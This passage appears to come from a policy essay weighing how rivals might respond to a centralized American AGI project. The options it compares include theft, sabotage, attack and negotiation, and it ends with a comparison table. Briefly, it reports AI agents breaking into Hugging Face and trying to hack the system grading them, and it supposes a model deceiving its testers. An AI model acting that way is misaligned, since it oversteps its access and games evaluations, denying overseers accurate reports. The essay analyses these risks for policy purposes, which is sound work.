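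Their argument about China starts with the American lead. If the United States pooled its chips and got further ahead, it could go more slowly later, so speeding up now might reduce racing overall. But they list several ways centralization could shrink the lead. China might centralize too, and might be better at it. A single American project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

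A merger could shrink the American lead if China responds by speeding up too, as an invented example shows. Suppose the United States needs 24 months to build AGI and China needs 36, a lead of 12 months. If a merger makes the Americans 20 percent faster, they finish in 20 months and lead by 16. If China also becomes 20 percent faster, it finishes in 30 months and the lead falls to 10, because the same proportional speedup saves more months for the country with more work left. The lead would stay at 12 months or more only if China sped up by no more than 12.5 percent. AGI would also arrive four months sooner, with less safety research done beforehand.

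Even a government with a longer lead might not use it to pause. Davidson and Hadshar worry that a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. The argument used to justify a project could therefore matter as much as its lead, though Congress would be more willing to fund a project meant to win a race than one meant to allow a pause.

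Overall, they judge the effect on the race with China to be unclear, and they warn against great confidence that centralization would be good. Their tentative best guess is that it would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. In explaining that guess, however, they go beyond their own analysis and say that centralization would prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal weights. The evidence for a Chinese speed-up is thin, as Benjamin Todd's conversations in China suggest. Their best guess does not depend on a speed-up, since a project with too much power would be dangerous even if China did nothing. Their claim that centralization would do little to prevent an AI takeover depends on one much more.

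### Costs that the lead does not show

A project that fears spies will admit fewer outsiders, including those who could find its mistakes. Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

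A national project could give evaluators security clearances, but it would choose whom to clear and could forbid them to publish. Fewer people outside the project could recognise malpractice, a problem Forethought raises about any single project. Theft would further weaken outside scrutiny, because each discovery of a spy would strengthen the case for keeping outsiders away.

Secrecy also keeps other laboratories from learning about accidents. Amodei wrote partly in response to an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He wants every company to act as if the incident had happened to it. A classified project could hide a similar accident, and a Chinese laboratory using the same training method might then repeat it.

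Fear of an attack can shorten tests even if nobody attacks. Suppose the project's managers think there is a 10 percent chance each month that a strike will wreck their main site. A six-month test then has a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of finishing before a strike, and a two-month test has an 81 percent chance. Managers who put finishing the system above almost everything else would choose the shorter test. To defend the site, they might also give the new AI control of networks before they knew whether they could trust it.

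Sabotage could damage the safety work. Attackers who corrupt training data to make a model less capable cannot know exactly what else they have changed. They also give engineers an easy explanation for any strange behaviour. If a model deceived its testers, the engineers might blame Chinese tampering, restore an older copy and carry on, even if the deception came from their own training method. A missile strike could destroy the computers that monitor the model, and the owner might rush the surviving copies to sites with weaker controls.

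Stolen weights come without most of the original safeguards. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as a trained refusal to help with weapons, and a thief can try to train them away. The monitoring software, the limits on internet access and the staff who know the model's faults all stay with the original developer. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and he admits that Anthropic has had incidents too, but any thief would know the model less well than the people who built it.

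Theft might still be less dangerous than a counterproject that builds its own model in a hurry, because the stolen model has been through at least some of the owner's tests, and the thief may get the test results too. That advantage would last only until the thief started improving the model. Centralization may help more against theft by criminals or smaller states. Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to be harder to steal from, which would stop weaker thieves, but China would have the skill to keep trying and a stronger motive.

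A consortium's main hidden drawback is slow decisions. If its members took two months to agree on each of three major steps, they would use up six months of a 12-month lead, though much less time would be lost if testers kept working during the debates. Slowness is more dangerous when members need to stop the system. A consortium could reduce this danger by letting any of several officials halt the system immediately and requiring a vote to restart it.

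### Does mutual sabotage buy time for alignment?

One argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that even if deterrence fails and sabotage happens, both projects slow down and safety researchers gain time. In the 12-month example, mutual sabotage is the only response that delays the Chinese system, from month 12 to month 18.

Six months of delay may be hard to achieve, though. Lifland's group modelled the effect of postponing a company's pretraining run, the large first stage of training, by six weeks while the rest of its research continued. The median delay to dangerous capabilities was only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Sabotage would also waste the computing time already used and might disrupt other work, but the result suggests that an attacker who spoiled one big training run could gain much less time than the run had taken.

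The same group found a larger effect from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build later ones. Requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. They imply that slowing the use of AI in AI research gains more time than delaying a training run. Inspectors or regulators might be able to enforce limits on how a rival uses its own models, but a saboteur hardly could.

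Critics of sabotage argue that it would make the work more secretive. The nuclear record partly supports them, since Iraq and Iran both became more secretive after attacks on their nuclear sites. An AGI project's data centres would be harder to hide, but the project could shut out evaluators just by hiding its progress.

Whether the extra time is worth this secrecy depends on how much the secrecy slows safety research. Suppose safety researchers do one unit of useful work a month when they can study the best models. Without sabotage, they would do 12 units before the Chinese system arrived in month 12. Mutual sabotage would give them 18 months, but if secrecy cut their output to 0.4 units a month, they would do only 7.2. The delay would help only if they kept more than two thirds of their normal output. Researchers inside the projects might manage that, but those outside probably would not.

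Sabotage is also unlikely to delay both sides equally. Each attacker wants to delay its rival and protect itself, so the equal six-month delay in the table is the result attackers are least likely to aim for. If the Americans lost six months and the Chinese lost two, the American lead would fall from 12 months to 8, and the deadline would move by only two months.

A negotiated slowdown could give both sides the same six months without damaged models or hidden laboratories. Kumari reports that Amodei's conditions for a slowdown are strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. Amodei's options range from a ban on certain dangerous uses to a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He thinks a broad limit on progress would be much harder because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. That incentive is a good reason to expect little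 from diplomacy soon, but mutual sabotage would not remove it and would give each side a new grievance.

### The eight responses compared

The table compares each response with a case in which outsiders leave the project alone. E marks a judgement supported by some evidence, either from earlier technologies or from what governments and AI companies already do. I marks an inference, including results that come only from models. No entry is based on observations of a real national AGI project.

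| Response | Lead | Secrecy | War risk | Risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Unchanged (I) | Unchanged (I) | Low (I) | Lower if the leader spends its lead on tests (I) |
| Bargain for entry | Shrinks if partners take knowledge home (E) | Lower among members, who still hide some work (E) | Lower while members need the project (I) | Lower if members can stop unsafe work, higher if decisions stall (I) |
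| Hedge with other weapons | Unchanged (I) | Little change (I) | Lower if the nuclear deterrent looks safe (I) | Little change (I) |
| Build a counterproject | Shrinks (I) | Higher, as in China's chipmaking project (E) | Higher if one side expects to lose (I) | Higher, because two projects hurry (I) |
| Steal | Shrinks (E), perhaps to almost nothing (I) | Higher, as companies already guard their models' reasoning (E) | Low, since states spy constantly without fighting (E) | Higher once the thief runs or improves the model without safeguards (I) |
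| Sabotage covertly | Shrinks if only the leader suffers (I) | Higher (I) | Fairly low in past cases (E), less certain between nuclear powers (I) | Higher if safety work suffers, lower if both sides really slow down (I) |
| Attack openly | Shrinks by months or more, judging by nuclear sites (E) | Much higher, as in Iraq and Iran (E) | High between nuclear powers (I) | Higher, because survivors hurry and hide (I) |
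| Threaten an attack | Unchanged unless someone carries out the threat (I) | Higher if the leader hides, lower if it accepts inspectors (I) | Higher in a crisis (I) | Lower if both sides hold back, higher if the leader rushes (I) |
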